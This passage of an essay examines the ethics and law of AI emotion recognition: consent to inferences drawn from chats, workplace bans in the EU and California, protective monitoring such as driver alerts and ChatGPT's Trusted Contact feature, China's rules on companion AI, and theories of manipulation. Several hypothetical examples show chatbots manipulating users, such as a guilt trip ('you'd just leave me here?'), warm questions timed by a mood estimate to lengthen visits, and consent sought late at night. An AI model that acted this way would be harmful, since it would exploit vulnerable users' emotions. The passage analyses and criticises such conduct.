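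| Recipient and use | All inferences | About relationships | About interests |
|---|---|---|---|
| The AI platform, to improve conversations | 3.75 | 3.11 | 4.17 |
| Advertisers, to target advertisements | 2.58 | 2.09 | 2.89 |
| Other companies' tools, to act for the user | 2.34 | 2.03 | 2.61 |

Each row combines a recipient with a use, so the figures don't show the effect of either alone. One participant minded advertisements less than a chatbot "changing how it talks to you", which is what an assistant does when it adapts to a user's mood. The fairly high scores for the platform may therefore overstate how readily people would accept such adaptation.

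Participants had typed every message themselves, but many did not regard this as permission to draw lasting conclusions about them. One had brainstormed about acting for a business course, and the tool listed acting as a personal interest. Participants wanted to be able to correct or withdraw wrong inferences, to stop other companies from seeing some accurate ones, and to have some inferences expire when a task ended. Several wanted the platform to ask before it shared anything.

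California law already provides some of these controls. It gives consumers the right to know what personal information a business holds about them, to correct it and to have it deleted, according to the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection and a privacy group it quotes. A right to correct inferences would help with the 22 of the 215 that participants found both inaccurate and uncomfortable. The 15 that they found accurate but uncomfortable, such as one about gender identity, contain nothing to correct, so people also need a right to delete an inference or restrict its use.

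Correcting an inference can also require people to reveal more about themselves. A nurse whom the assistant mistakes for a lonely insomniac, for example, has to tell it that she works nights. The right to correct inferences limits the damage from those people did not foresee. But because they exercise it afterwards, it cannot show that people who agreed to the collection of their data also agreed to what was inferred from it.

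The study is small, and its participants were mostly young and familiar with AI. People willing to upload their chat history to a research tool may also worry less about privacy than others do. The inferences came from the researchers' tool, so they show what a company could infer from such chats, not what OpenAI had inferred.

### Involuntary signs, bystanders and loaded questions

People can refuse to share something in a typed message by leaving it out, but they can't do this with their pulse. Prégent (2026) notes in *Emotional privacy*, a doctoral thesis at Leiden University, that engineers worried from the start that people would conceal their feelings. Heart rate and skin conductance appealed to these engineers partly because people can't easily control them. A woman who wants to keep her divorce from a chatbot can avoid mentioning it. If a wristband reads her stress, her only choice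 is whether to wear it, so her consent to wearing it has to cover everything it later picks up.

People also read each other's blushes and trembling hands without permission, and few would call that a violation. Prégent accepts this, since a theory that treated every involuntary loss of control over personal information as wrong would condemn ordinary looking and listening. She distinguishes these ordinary encounters from an environment that someone has engineered to make people's emotions easy to read. A friend who notices a blush may misread it or tactfully pretend not to have seen it, but neither is possible when a sensor records every blush and reports it to a manager.

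Some organisations also monitor people without asking them. According to the legal website Slaw, Network Rail, which runs Britain's railway infrastructure, secretly tested Amazon's Rekognition software at several stations in 2024. The software scanned passengers for emotional responses and demographic traits, partly to "maximise advertising and retail revenue". Even if a clear sign at the entrance had disclosed the scanning, passengers could have avoided it only by missing their train.

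Chatbots can also make inferences about bystanders. When the woman mentions a friend who has not called, the assistant can infer something about the friend, who may not know about the conversation. The woman can consent to inferences about herself but not on her friend's behalf. A company could instruct its system to draw no conclusions about other people's feelings, but the system might then give worse advice about a quarrel. A more practical limit is to let the system use such inferences in the conversation but not keep them or build a profile of the friend.

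The system asking for consent may also be able to influence the answer. Bakir and colleagues cite a 2019 argument by Bakir and others that persuasion is manipulative unless people are well informed and choose freely, without threats or incentives. Suppose 40 of 100 users agree to mood tracking when asked on a plain screen at noon, but 70 of 100 similar users agree when a chatbot asks at one in the morning, after a warm conversation. At least 30 of those 70 agreed because of when or how the chatbot asked. This could happen without anyone at the company planning it, if the company tested many versions of the request and kept the one that most users accepted.

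A company can make consent more likely to be valid by asking everyone in the same words, on a separate screen, at a time that does not depend on the user's mood. It could also ask again the next day, before monitoring begins. Banning every incentive seems too strict. Monteiro and colleagues paid each participant $20, which hardly invalidates their consent. A heating discount in exchange for mood data would be more troubling if the household couldn't otherwise afford to keep warm.

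### The surgeon and the flawless reading

Many objections to emotion recognition would be weaker if it worked perfectly, so Prégent assumes in her thesis that it does and asks what would still be wrong. In one of her scenarios, Marie, a senior surgeon, is in a bitter custody dispute and has sought counselling. After a rough morning, she is glad to get to work, where she can concentrate on her operations. The hospital has installed monitors that check whether staff are emotionally fit to operate. A screen displays "Not emotionally ready to proceed", the system temporarily stops her from signing pre-operative orders, and a coordinator books a well-being talk. Her colleagues look up in surprise.

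The monitor has correctly read the emotions of Marie, a surgeon. In Universiteit Leiden's *What would happen to human interaction if AI could read our emotions?* (2026), an article on the research, Prégent objects that the technology forces Marie to expose part of her private life. Marie has to explain what is happening at home to defend her ability to work, and her colleagues may start to see her usual calm as a pretence. Prégent says that Marie has lost her expressive discretion, the ability to manage how visible her emotions are to others.

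The ability to hide feelings matters to other people as well. Prégent (2026), in *Technosocial risks of ‘ideal’ emotion recognition technologies*, describes a clinician who hides her own fear to reassure a patient. If a device displayed the fear, her calm voice would no longer comfort him. Someone who apologises may also still feel irritated while sincerely intending to make amends, and if a screen shows the irritation, the apology may fail. Prégent concludes that greater accuracy does not by itself justify using such systems, and can be a reason to restrict them.

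A critic could reply that the monitor in Marie's case is not flawless, because it confuses distress with unfitness, and she may be unhappy and still operate well. The hospital could learn what it needs to know by testing her reaction times and the steadiness of her hands, without learning about her emotions. This is a good objection to the hospital's policy, but it doesn't fully answer Prégent. If the monitor were also right that Marie was unfit, her patients' safety would be a strong reason to stop her from operating, but not to let the whole surgical floor find out. A private message would protect the patients equally well and leave her free to decide what to tell her colleagues.

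The scenario is also a prediction about how people would behave, and they might adapt. If monitors showed that surgeons are often anxious, colleagues might learn to ignore the readings. Prégent does not call for complete opacity, and sees possible benefits in detecting neurological disorders early. Her case shows only that a true reading can harm someone when it reaches people they had reason to keep it from.

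As a committed surgeon, Marie may want her hospital to protect patients by every reasonable means, including monitors. Prégent uses this against the philosopher Leonhard Menges's theory that passing on information about someone infringes her privacy if it conflicts with her deep, stable desires or does not express them. By that test, the monitor might not infringe Marie's privacy, but she would still have lost control over how she appears at work. An employer therefore cannot infer an employee's consent from her support for the purpose of the monitoring.

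### Laws that give consent no force

Under some laws, an employee's consent does not make emotion monitoring legal. Since 2 February 2025, the EU's AI Act has prohibited AI systems that infer people's emotions in workplaces and educational institutions, except for medical or safety reasons, according to *Prohibited practices*, a page by the German regulator Bundesnetzagentur. The ban has no exception for workers or students who consent. The European Commission's non-binding *Commission Guidelines on prohibited artificial intelligence practices* (2025) explain that the ban covers these two settings because of their imbalance of power.

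Unequal power undermines consent. An employee who refuses monitoring may fear for her job. Her employer can promise not to penalise her, but if someone else gets the promotion, she can't check why. Once most of her colleagues have agreed, her refusal may also look like a sign that she has something to hide, so even employees who are happy to agree make refusal harder for the others. The employer therefore can't tell whether an employee agreed willingly or out of fear.

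The Commission interprets "workplace" broadly to include job applicants and volunteers. A call centre may not use voice recognition to track its employees' anger, but this ban does not cover tracking its customers' anger. A school may not use software to infer whether its pupils are interested or attentive. It may track their eyes during an online exam to detect cheating, as long as the software does not also infer anxiety.

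Some of the Commission's examples show that the ban does not apply where the pressure is absent. A call centre may use emotion recognition to train staff if the results are not shared with the personnel department and cannot affect anyone's assessment or promotion. An adult may choose to use a language app that reads her emotions, but a school may not require its students to use it.

The Commission wants the two exceptions read narrowly. The medical exception covers assistance for employees with autism, for example, but not the detection of burnout or depression at work. "Safety" means protecting life and health, so preventing theft does not count. An employer may monitor the stress of people who handle dangerous chemicals if the danger requires it, but may not reuse the data to judge their performance. The employer must also consider whether a less intrusive method would work. Marie's hospital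 could cite patient safety, but it would have to explain why a test of her reactions would not be enough.

The Commission limits the ban to inferences from biometric data, which include the face, the voice and typing rhythm. The ban therefore covers software that infers an employee's anger from how she types, but not software that infers it from the words of her emails. Both kinds of software could reveal anger that she wants to keep from her manager.

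California followed with AB 1883, which Governor Gavin Newsom signed on 30 September 2026 (Governor of California, *California’s nation-leading AI framework just got stronger*, 2026). The law bars employers from using an AI surveillance tool on employees to recognise, infer or predict anyone's emotional state, or to collect data from their nervous systems (text in GovBuddy, *AB 1883*, 2026). It makes no exception for employees who consent, though it exempts some aircraft, space and defence work. Each violation carries a penalty of up to $500. Californian laws typically take effect on 1 January of the following year, according to HR Dive.

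The Californian law is broader than the EU ban in one respect. Its definition of surveillance tools includes those that collect communications, so it seems to cover inferences from the wording of emails. It is narrower in other respects, since it protects employees but does not mention job applicants or students. It also allows employers to use surveillance tools "to ensure safety". The April version that the Assembly committee analysed allowed this only if the tool did not infer emotions. The final text omits that condition, so an employer might argue that a tool used for safety may infer emotions. Legislators also removed a provision that let employees sue, as the successive versions in CalMatters' *AB 1883* (2026) show. Enforcement now falls mainly to the state's Labor Commissioner and public prosecutors.

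The two laws rest on partly different reasons. The EU's legislators also cited serious doubts about whether emotion recognition works, and Universiteit Leiden reports that the Act's limits are largely a response to unreliable systems. If the systems improve, that reason will weaken, but the argument from unequal power will still hold, because an accurate reading gives an employer more leverage over an employee than an inaccurate one. California's Assembly committee bases its analysis on privacy, which it says people should not have to give up for a job.

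### The case against a ban

Opponents of AB 1883 argued that it would stop useful monitoring. A coalition of business groups, which the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection quotes, listed tools that detect shouting, calls for help, unsafe driving, or inappropriate behaviour towards customers. The groups agreed that employers' use of such tools should be limited, especially against employees, but objected to "a blanket prohibition". They were criticising a broader draft that also restricted facial recognition and the analysis of how people walk.

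Most of their examples do not require a program to infer an emotion. A microphone can detect a scream without classifying it as fear, and a camera can detect that a driver is looking at his phone. The Commission likewise says that counting how often a newsreader smiles is not emotion recognition, but concluding that she is happy is. HR Dive reports that Burger King's headset assistant can identify friendly phrases. Counting how often a cashier says "welcome" does not infer her mood, but she may feel as much pressure to sound cheerful as if it did.

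A deeper objection is that unequal power does not usually make consent worthless. Employees agree to wages, night shifts and medical examinations even though their employers have more power. If none of those agreements counted, hardly anyone could validly accept a job. Defenders of the bans need to explain why emotion monitoring is different. They can point out that an employee knows the hours of a night shift but can't foresee what a camera will infer from her face, and that she can't choose to stop giving the signals it reads. These differences justify stricter rules for emotion monitoring than for shift work, but it is less clear that they justify a complete ban.

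The bans also leave out many people who have little power. A tenant whose landlord installs an emotion-reading camera, or a lonely man who depends on a chatbot for company, may find it harder to refuse than a well-paid engineer does. The EU treats permitted emotion recognition as high-risk and separately prohibits some harmful manipulation, but it does not rule out consent in these cases. This could be a reason to extend the bans or replace them with a rule based on how hard it is for each person to refuse. Such a rule would reflect people's circumstances better but would be harder to enforce, because officials would have to investigate each one.

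A ban also prevents some arrangements that employees might want. A nurse might welcome a wristband from her hospital that warned her, and only her, when her stress was rising. The Commission says that employers may not generally monitor stress at work, even for health reasons. A more flexible rule could allow the wristband if the readings never left it and the hospital could not find out who wore one. These conditions would remove most of the pressure that justifies the ban. But nurses would have to trust that the readings stayed on the device, and an inspector would have to check this in every product and after every software update.

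## Monitoring people for their own protection

A nurse who asks for a stress-reading wristband has chosen to be monitored, but many people monitoring could protect have never asked for it, and some would refuse. A company that monitors them anyway needs a justification other than consent, and the usual one is that monitoring can prevent serious harm.

### The case for looking

The argument starts from a duty that most people accept in ordinary life:

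1. Anyone who can prevent a grave harm at little cost, without wronging anybody, should do so.
2. A company that runs a chatbot can detect many users who are in despair, because they tell the chatbot about it.
3. Detecting them and responding gently costs little and wrongs nobody.
4. So the company should detect them and respond.

There is good evidence for the second premise. More than a million people a week discuss suicide or self-harm with ChatGPT, according to an estimate in NPR's *ChatGPT has a feature to help those in crisis* (2026) based on data from OpenAI, the chatbot's maker. If a company knows this, not looking for these users is also a choice. The chatbot will answer them anyway, and a brisk, practical answer may be a bad one for someone who has just hinted that she wants to die. A company that measures how long its users stay would also struggle to explain why it doesn't check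 whether they are in danger.

The third premise is weaker. To detect despair, a system has to analyse intimate messages. If it then asks the writer a gentle question, it will rarely wrong her, but it might if it calls her mother. The argument therefore supports looking for signs of grave harm and responding mildly. It doesn't settle what to do about someone who understands the danger and wants to be left alone.

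### Mill's bridge

In *On Liberty* (1859), John Stuart Mill imagined a man about to cross a bridge that an officer knows is unsafe. If there is no time to warn him, the officer may seize him and pull him back. Mill thought this would not really infringe the man's liberty, because liberty means doing what one wants, and he does not want to fall into the river. If the bridge is only risky, the officer should warn him and let him decide, unless he is a child, delirious, or too agitated or absorbed to think.

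The American legal philosopher Joel Feinberg developed this idea in *Harm to Self* (1986). Soft paternalism allows others to stop a person from harming herself only if her choice is not substantially voluntary, or while they find out whether it is. Hard paternalism also allows them to override a fully voluntary choice. Feinberg accepted soft paternalism and rejected hard paternalism. He also thought that the more serious and less reversible the harm, the more voluntary a choice must be before others have to respect it.

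Soft paternalism gives monitoring a legitimate purpose, since nobody can check whether a choice is voluntary without knowing something about the person's state. It also limits what the system may do with what it learns. A woman might ask her assistant in the afternoon not to let her stay up past midnight, then later tell it to forget that. The assistant may remind her of the request and perhaps ask her to wait five minutes, in case she is acting on impulse. If she still wants to talk, it should let her, because one night of short sleep is a small harm.

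Defenders of hard paternalism can point to seat-belt laws, which bind people who know the risks and still dislike wearing a belt. But a seat belt barely inconveniences its wearer, and legislators don't need to know anything about her to see that it will help. An assistant that refused to talk after midnight would rely on its own estimate of what is good for a particular person.

### Warning drivers

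Driver monitoring is the easiest case to justify, partly because a tired or distracted driver also endangers other people. Even someone who rejects all paternalism can therefore accept it as a way to protect pedestrians.

EU law requires new motor vehicles to have both a drowsiness warning and a distraction warning. The distraction warning became compulsory in all new cars and vans in July 2026. The European Commission's *Annexes to the Commission Delegated Regulation* (2023) require it to react when the driver's gaze stays too long in a zone more than 30 degrees below eye level. By default this zone excludes the windows, so the system must detect a driver reading a phone in her lap but need not detect one staring out of the side window at an accident. It must show a visual signal and also make a sound or vibrate, and it may intensify the warning until she looks up. Depending on the model,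 she can switch off the warning or the whole system, but it comes back on when she next starts the car.

The EU's General Safety Regulation requires the car to process the readings in a closed system and delete them immediately afterwards, and no third party may have access to them at any time. The technical rules also forbid the system to identify the driver. An insurer therefore cannot lawfully use the device to find out how often the driver looked away.

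Most drivers who have such a system seem to like it. *Subaru owners see value in driver attention system* (2025), from the American road-safety institute IIHS, reports a survey of nearly 3,500 owners of cars with a camera that detects distraction and drowsiness. Of these, 87 per cent kept the system on most or all of the time, and 70 per cent wanted it in their next car. According to the study itself, *Subaru drivers' experiences with the DriverFocus driver monitoring system*, only 4 per cent had turned it off in their settings, mainly because it gave too many alerts or annoyed them. Most drivers reported some false alarms, though IIHS suspects that many of these were correct. Some drivers, for example, had looked away to adjust the radio and did not think of that as distraction. Twelve per cent said the system had warned them when they were about to fall asleep.

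Owners' satisfaction does not prove that the warnings prevent crashes. Distraction and drowsiness contribute to four in ten serious injury crashes, according to Monash University's *Driver monitoring technology could prevent thousands of serious road injuries*, which forecasts that the benefits of driver monitoring will far exceed its costs. The forecast concerns a safety-rating protocol that goes further than the EU's rules by expecting the car to take over and stop safely if necessary. In Automotive World's *Smart Eye and Greater Than reveal the extent to which ADDW alerts*, two companies that sell monitoring and risk-analysis products report a smaller and briefer effect among fleet drivers. They found that an alert immediately reduced crash risk by about 10 per cent, but that the risk was generally back to its earlier level after two minutes. This must be an estimate of risk, because crashes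 are too rare to count over two minutes. The Commission has to report by July 2027 on whether the EU's required safety systems work as intended.

The case is also easy because the device has a narrow aim, is meant to prevent an undisputed harm, and detects a state that anyone can check. A tester can sit in the driver's seat, look at the gear stick and time the warning. The basic test uses someone without glasses, a hat or a beard unless the manufacturer chooses otherwise, so passing it proves little about how well the device works for drivers who have them. The driver gets the feedback at once and can judge it for herself. A wrong warning takes a second or two of her time and isn't reported to anyone else.

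### Detecting suicidal distress

Suicide is a more serious harm than most crashes, but a chatbot can't detect despair as easily as a car can detect where its driver is looking. People mention suicide when they are joking, quoting song lyrics, writing novels or asking on behalf of a friend, while someone in real danger may write only about practical matters.

A chatbot that detects possible danger can change its own answers or alert somebody. OpenAI trains ChatGPT to refuse all users' requests for self-harm instructions, respond calmly and suggest helplines. OpenAI's *Introducing Trusted Contact in ChatGPT* (2026) describes a feature, available since May 2026, that can also alert a person the user has chosen in advance. An adult user nominates another adult, who has a week to accept. If automated monitoring then detects talk of self-harm that suggests a serious danger, ChatGPT tells the user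 that it may notify the contact and encourages her to contact that person herself. A small team of trained reviewers aims to review the case within an hour. If the reviewers also think the danger may be serious, the contact receives a short message that self-harm came up and a suggestion to check in, but no transcript. Parents can also receive alerts about a teenager whose account is linked to theirs.

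This arrangement is close to what soft paternalism recommends. The user chooses the contact when she can think clearly, she knows about the alert before it goes out, and the contact can only talk to her. Human review is important because most automatic alerts about something as rare as an acute crisis could be false, but it also means a stranger reads some of her most private writing.

Nobody has yet shown that the feature saves lives. OpenAI told NPR that adoption was "good" but gave no numbers. The launch announcement relies on expert opinion that social connection protects people, since there were no results yet. The feature is also hard to find. NPR's reporter, her editor and several other users had never received a notice about it. When a colleague who was new to ChatGPT asked the voice version about it, the chatbot suggested that she might be thinking of another app.

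Some people at risk want such a feature. The psychologist Ursula Whiteside told NPR that members of her support groups, who have had suicidal thoughts or survived attempts, wanted to choose a contact in advance. But Jennifer Lockman, who runs a suicide prevention clinic, pointed out that people who are seriously considering suicide often believe they are a burden to others. They may be the least willing to choose a contact, and people without friends or family have no one to choose.

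A company could reach these people by sending alerts without asking them first, but some users would then hide their distress. Suppose that 100 users would tell a chatbot about suicidal thoughts if they knew it would tell nobody. Each of them gains a benefit b from a supportive reply. Once the company announces compulsory alerts, 30 of them stay silent. The detector catches 90 per cent of the other 70, which is 63 people, and the alert gives each of them an extra benefit a:

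- Without alerts: 100b
- With alerts: 70b + 63a

The alerts do more good than harm only if 63a is greater than 30b, where a is the extra benefit of an alert and b is the benefit of the reply. This means a must be at least about half of b. It will be far more than that if an alert brings a friend in time, but it could be negative if the alert brings an angry father. These invented figures leave out false alarms, and nobody has published real figures. Making the alerts optional avoids most of this problem, because people who dislike the idea can decline them and still talk freely.

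Suicidal wishes often pass, and death is irreversible, so there is a strong case for delaying someone in a crisis and finding out more. But a terminally ill woman may have discussed assisted dying with her doctors and family for months, in a country where it is legal. Once a check has shown that her decision is settled and informed, Feinberg's soft paternalism gives no reason to alert anyone, yet a detector that responds to what she writes might flag her every week.

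### When the alert goes to the police

The same monitoring can find people who threaten others. In September 2026 the Canadian province of British Columbia and a local school board sued OpenAI over a school shooting in Tumbler Ridge. They allege that the company flagged the attacker's account in June 2025 and chose not to tell the police (Sharma, 2026, *B.C. sues OpenAI*). No court has tested the allegations or applied a duty to warn to an AI company. The case has started a wider debate about whether developers should report threats or keep users' conversations confidential (Kitson, 2026, *OpenAI faces lawsuit after Tumbler Ridge shooter uses ChatGPT for tactical advice*).

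OpenAI referred more than 200 cases to law enforcement in the third quarter of 2026 (Rijo, 2026, *OpenAI made over 200 law enforcement referrals in Q3 2026*). The company gave no baseline, so outsiders can't tell whether this is a lot. They also can't tell from the total how many of the people referred were dangerous.

Preventing an attack on a school protects other people, so it is not paternalism and can justify measures that protecting someone from herself does not. But a user in despair cannot see how a company distinguishes the two. If she has read that some conversations reach the police, she may decide not to mention her frightening thoughts. A company that reports threats to others could reduce this fear by stating exactly what it reports and promising not to report conversations to the police when only the user is in danger. The drawback of this promise is that the police are sometimes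 the only people who can reach someone in time.

### Dependence on companions, and China's measures

Dependence on a companion app is even harder to assess, because people disagree about whether it is harmful. A widower who talks to a chatbot for three hours a day may be withdrawing from his friends, or he may have outlived them. A system can't tell which is true from the hours alone. He also doesn't get the quick feedback a driver gets about whether the system is right.

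China nevertheless requires companies to look for signs of dependence in users, under its Interim Measures on human-like AI services, which took effect on 15 July 2026. The Measures stem partly from a worry that children will withdraw from other people. Xinhua (2026), the state news agency, reported that in a 2025 survey of more than 8,500 Chinese minors, over 60 per cent had used AI and more than 20 per cent said they wanted to chat only with AI, not real people.

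The Measures cover services that imitate a person's character, thinking and way of communicating to offer continuing emotional interaction, such as care, company or support. *人工知能擬人化インタラクティブサービス管理暫定弁法* (2026), a full translation of the final text by the Japanese law firm シティユーワ法律事務所, lists customer service, question answering, work assistants, education and scientific research as exempt, provided they do not involve continuing emotional interaction. A work assistant that regularly keeps a lonely woman company at one in the morning might therefore lose its exemption.

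Providers must promptly identify risks to their users' safety. If a user shows extreme mood swings, the service must produce calming replies and encourage her to seek help. If she clearly shows that her life or health is in danger, for example from suicide, or if she faces or has suffered a major financial loss, the provider must help her and promptly contact her guardian or emergency contact. If she shows signs of excessive dependence, the provider must remind her with a pop-up or similar notice that the content comes from AI. Providers must also give every user a reminder about time after each two hours of continuous use. Latham & Watkins' *China Introduces Rules for AI Companion and Emotional Interaction Services* (2026) lists this reminder among the measures for users who show signs of dependence, but in the final text it applies to everyone.

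The regulator, 国家互联网信息办公室 (2025) (the Cyberspace Administration of China), had proposed more intrusive rules in a draft of December 2025:

| Subject | Draft | Final text |
|---|---|---|
| Reading the user | Providers must assess users' emotions and degree of dependence | Providers must identify safety risks; no separate duty to assess emotions |
| Explicit talk of suicide | A human takes over the conversation, and the provider contacts a guardian or emergency contact | The provider gives help and contacts a guardian or emergency contact; no human takeover |
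| Two hours of use | A reminder to pause | A reminder to keep an eye on the time |
| Serious safety risks | If a user is at serious risk, the provider restricts or stops the service and reports to the authorities | If the service itself poses a serious risk, the provider restricts or stops it and keeps records; no duty to report |
| Virtual relatives | Banned for elderly users | Banned for minors, as are virtual partners |

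Dropping the human takeover was probably wise. Singer and Sheehan (2026), in *China Is Worried About AI Companions. Here's What It's Doing About Them*, cite the scholar Jeremy Daum's objection that a stranger suddenly joining a conversation the user thought was private could make things worse. Dropping the explicit duty to assess emotions changes less than it seems to, because a provider must still look for mood swings and dependence in order to respond to them, and its safety assessment must cover how it identifies users in extreme states.

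Most of the final rules are soft paternalism toward adults, who face no cap on their hours and can dismiss each reminder. The notice that they are talking to a machine corrects a false belief they might hold, as Mill's officer does when he warns the man about the bridge. But people often become dependent without holding any false belief. The widower knows that his companion is software, and may prefer it because it never tires of him.

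The duty to contact someone is harder to defend. The Measures require providers to ask users for a guardian or emergency contact when they register, so an adult does not choose this protection as freely as a ChatGPT user chooses a trusted contact. Suppose a man tells his AI companion that he has gambled away his savings. The provider must contact the person he named, perhaps his daughter, even if he is thinking clearly and wants to tell her himself. The money is already gone, so the alert can't prevent that loss. It might still protect him from despair or further losses, but that is a reason to ask him before contacting her.

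According to *价值嵌入与程序防御* (辛, 2026), American rules treat users as rational people who decide for themselves how close to get to a chatbot, and intervene only in extreme cases such as suicide, while China's draft treats users as vulnerable and tries to protect their social relationships too. In practice the two approaches overlap. Singer and Sheehan note that California also requires a reminder to take a break, though after three hours rather than the two in China's draft. California relies more on users' right to sue, while China relies on regulators, who can fine a provider up to 200,000 yuan (about $30,000) if a violation harms someone's life or health, and can order it to stop the service.

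The Measures give special protection to minors and elderly people. In *人工智能拟人化互动服务的精准监管及其实现*, 董 and 汪 (2026) call this way of defining vulnerable groups too simple and propose that regulators also consider a person's mental condition. A depressed 35-year-old may well need more protection than a cheerful 70-year-old. But providers would have to monitor everyone more to find out who is depressed.

The way regulators define an emotional service can also discourage providers from trying to detect distress. Singer and Sheehan describe a proposal by the legal scholar Hong Yanqing for applying the draft. A conversation would count as emotional interaction if it met two of three conditions: the system recognises emotions, the results affect its replies, and it has a structured empathetic style. Under this test, a warm chatbot that never tried to detect distress would meet only one condition and fall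 outside the rules, even though its users might need protection more than users of a chatbot that did try.

Removing the duty to report users at risk ended one direct way for information about them to reach the Chinese state, but others remain. Providers need consent to give conversation data to third parties, unless the law provides otherwise, and they must cooperate with official inspections. The Ministry of Public Security, which runs the police, is one of the five bodies that issued the Measures. The conversation data may include users' opinions of the government as well as what they say about their despair.

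### One detector, two uses

A system that detects when people are vulnerable can be used to exploit them as well as to help them. A betting app that detects when a man is desperately chasing his losses can suggest that he take a break, or it can offer him a free bet to keep him gambling.

China's Measures forbid providers from making dependence a goal of the service or using psychological manipulation to push users into unreasonable decisions that harm them. These rules ban the exploitation directly, but to enforce them, an inspector would have to show why a user saw a particular offer at a particular moment. OpenAI's announcement limits what a trusted contact learns about a user, but does not mention whether the company may use its estimate of the user's distress for anything else.

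The EU's rules for cars largely avoid the problem, because the car deletes each reading at once and nobody can use it later. A chatbot can't fully do the same, because its user may want to keep the conversation, which is itself evidence of her emotional state, and because dependence becomes visible only over weeks or months. The company could still delete its estimate of her distress as soon as it had offered help, and keep it from the systems that choose advertisements and prices, but she couldn't check whether it had done so.

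## What makes an influence manipulative

Applying a rule against manipulation, such as the one in China's Measures, requires distinguishing manipulation from other influence. Philosophers agree on many examples of manipulation but not on what they have in common. Manipulation is influence that is wrongful or suspect because of how it works on a person, whatever its result. A doctor who honestly gives bad advice harms her patient without manipulating him, and a friend can manipulate someone into a decision that is good for that person.

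### Persuasion, coercion and deception

Susser, Roessler and Nissenbaum (2019), in *Online Manipulation*, distinguish persuasion, coercion and deception, three ideas related to manipulation, with the example of a manager at a car dealership who wants her sales team to work later. She can argue that customers shop late in summer, so longer hours would bring more commission, or she can offer overtime pay. Both are persuasion, because she makes her case or offer openly, and the staff can weigh it and refuse. If she threatens to sack them, she may be coercing them, since coercion leaves a person only one acceptable option. Coercion works only on people who understand the threat, and it doesn't cloud their thinking. If she has no power to sack anybody, she is also deceiving them, because she makes them believe something false.

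The assistant talking to the tired woman at one in the morning could remind her of the drive at six, lock her out until breakfast, or tell her that the service closes at half past one.

Susser and colleagues treat deception as one form of manipulation, but a person can also manipulate someone by saying only true things. *Characterizing Manipulation from AI Systems* (Carroll, Chan and colleagues, 2023) gives the example of someone who tries to keep another person off a plane by telling him about real recent crashes.

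An influence can fall between persuasion and coercion without being manipulative. Someone who dresses up for a job interview is neither arguing nor threatening, and one smart outfit is hardly evidence of what he is like at work. Yet it would be odd to call this manipulation, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Ethics of Manipulation* (2018) points out. *The Rise of Digital Manipulation* makes a similar point about a mental health chatbot that appeals to social stereotypes. We may find that the chatbot's influence is neither persuasion nor coercion and still not know whether anything is wrong with it.

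### Hidden influence

Susser and colleagues define manipulation as hidden influence, which changes what people believe, want, feel or do in ways they aren't aware of and couldn't easily become aware of. In *Technology, autonomy, and manipulation* (2019), they add that online manipulation targets and exploits weaknesses in how people make decisions.

They support this with two stories about a man who loves martinis but ought not to drink. In one, his friends parade the finest martinis in front of him until he has one. He knows what they are doing and can weigh it like any other temptation, so the decision is his own. In the other, different friends who know he worries about his weight post articles about the calories in alcohol where he is likely to see them. He stays sober, as he thinks he should. Susser and colleagues say that only the second group manipulated him, because he acted on their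 plan without knowing about it.

This account fits mood monitoring well. When a chatbot asks a lonely woman one more warm question, she can't see that an estimate of her loneliness prompted it.

The standard objection to the view that manipulation must be hidden is the open guilt trip. Suppose a chatbot says, "After everything we've talked about, you'd just leave me here?" The user knows exactly what this is meant to achieve, but most people would still call it manipulative, as they would a teenager's nagging for a new phone. Susser and colleagues reply that if the user can't resist the guilt, the chatbot has coerced her, and if she can resist but gives in, she has merely acted on a bad reason. This reclassifies the guilt trip without explaining why it seems so much like the hidden cases. Calling it coercion is also a stretch, since she can close the app.

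Defenders of the hidden-influence view must also say what has to be disclosed. The legal scholar Cass Sunstein asked whether a government that puts graphic warnings on cigarette packets must also explain the psychology that makes them work. Susser and colleagues answer that people rely on reasonable assumptions about why things are there, and that manipulation exploits those assumptions. A smoker correctly assumes that health officials want to put him off smoking. If the alcohol industry had secretly paid for the warnings to turn smokers into drinkers, he would rightly feel manipulated. By this standard, a chatbot's user may assume that it asks about her day for the sake of the conversation, and a company that uses the question to lengthen her visit exploits that assumption. The company could avoid the charge of manipulation by announcing what it does, although a lonely user might find it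 no easier to leave.

### Influence that bypasses reason

Manipulation in ordinary life rarely bypasses a person's reason entirely, although many people would say that this is what manipulation does. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy lists ten everyday tactics, including exaggeration, peer pressure and emotional blackmail, and none of them completely shuts down the target's thinking. An influence that did would be like subliminal advertising as people imagine it, where a flashed message makes someone buy a drink without any thought.

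On a looser version, any influence that doesn't work by giving reasons is manipulative. That includes helpful nudges, which change how options appear in ways that predictably affect choices, without removing any option or changing its cost much. A cafeteria manager who puts fruit at eye level will sell more fruit, partly to people who never thought about their health. If this is manipulation, it is very mild, and many people would not call it that.

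Defenders of nudges often say that a cafeteria has to put something at eye level. The encyclopedia responds with the example of Jones, who is on a crowded underground train on his way to a job interview. He can't avoid bumping into people, so he takes the opportunity to bump a rival candidate out of the door just as it closes. Jones was bound to bump into somebody, but that doesn't excuse pushing his rival off the train. In the same way, a social network must show posts in some order, but that doesn't make every order acceptable. The example refutes this defence of nudges, but it doesn't show that putting fruit at eye level is manipulative, since the cafeteria manager does nothing comparable to her customers.

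Susser and colleagues count a nudge as manipulative if it is hidden and exploits a weakness. They also note that most nudges treat everyone alike, whereas manipulators usually target a particular person's weaknesses. A system that reads moods can target each user's weaknesses and choose when to nudge.

Some philosophers have improved on the idea that manipulation bypasses reason. Massimo Renzo argues that a manipulator intentionally interferes with someone's efforts to respond properly to their reasons for acting. This account covers manipulators who use their victim's reasoning instead of evading it, as a good con artist does. But applying it requires deciding which reasons count. The woman at one in the morning has a reason to sleep and a reason to seek company, and the rival theories of her interest give them different weight.

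### Trickery and pressure

The philosopher Robert Noggle proposed in 1996 that a manipulator tries to make someone's mental states go wrong. A belief goes wrong if it is false, an emotion if it doesn't suit the situation, and attention if it dwells on something that matters little to the choice. Shakespeare's Iago does all of this to Othello, leaving him with false beliefs, baseless suspicions and a murderous rage. Noggle's account also explains why an app that openly guilt-trips users for closing it is manipulative, since they have no reason to feel guilty.

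*Interpersonal Manipulation* rejects this account but grants that it covers many standard cases. Nagging is hard for it to explain, because a parent who gives in to a nagging teenager may have no false beliefs or misplaced emotions. Philosophers also disagree about whose standard decides that a mental state is faulty. Noggle's original version uses the manipulator's own standard, so Iago manipulates Othello because he knows the suspicion he encourages is baseless. A ranking algorithm has no view on whether a reader's anger is justified, so on that version it could never manipulate anyone. Others use an objective standard, which can apply to an algorithm but requires somebody to judge which emotions are appropriate.

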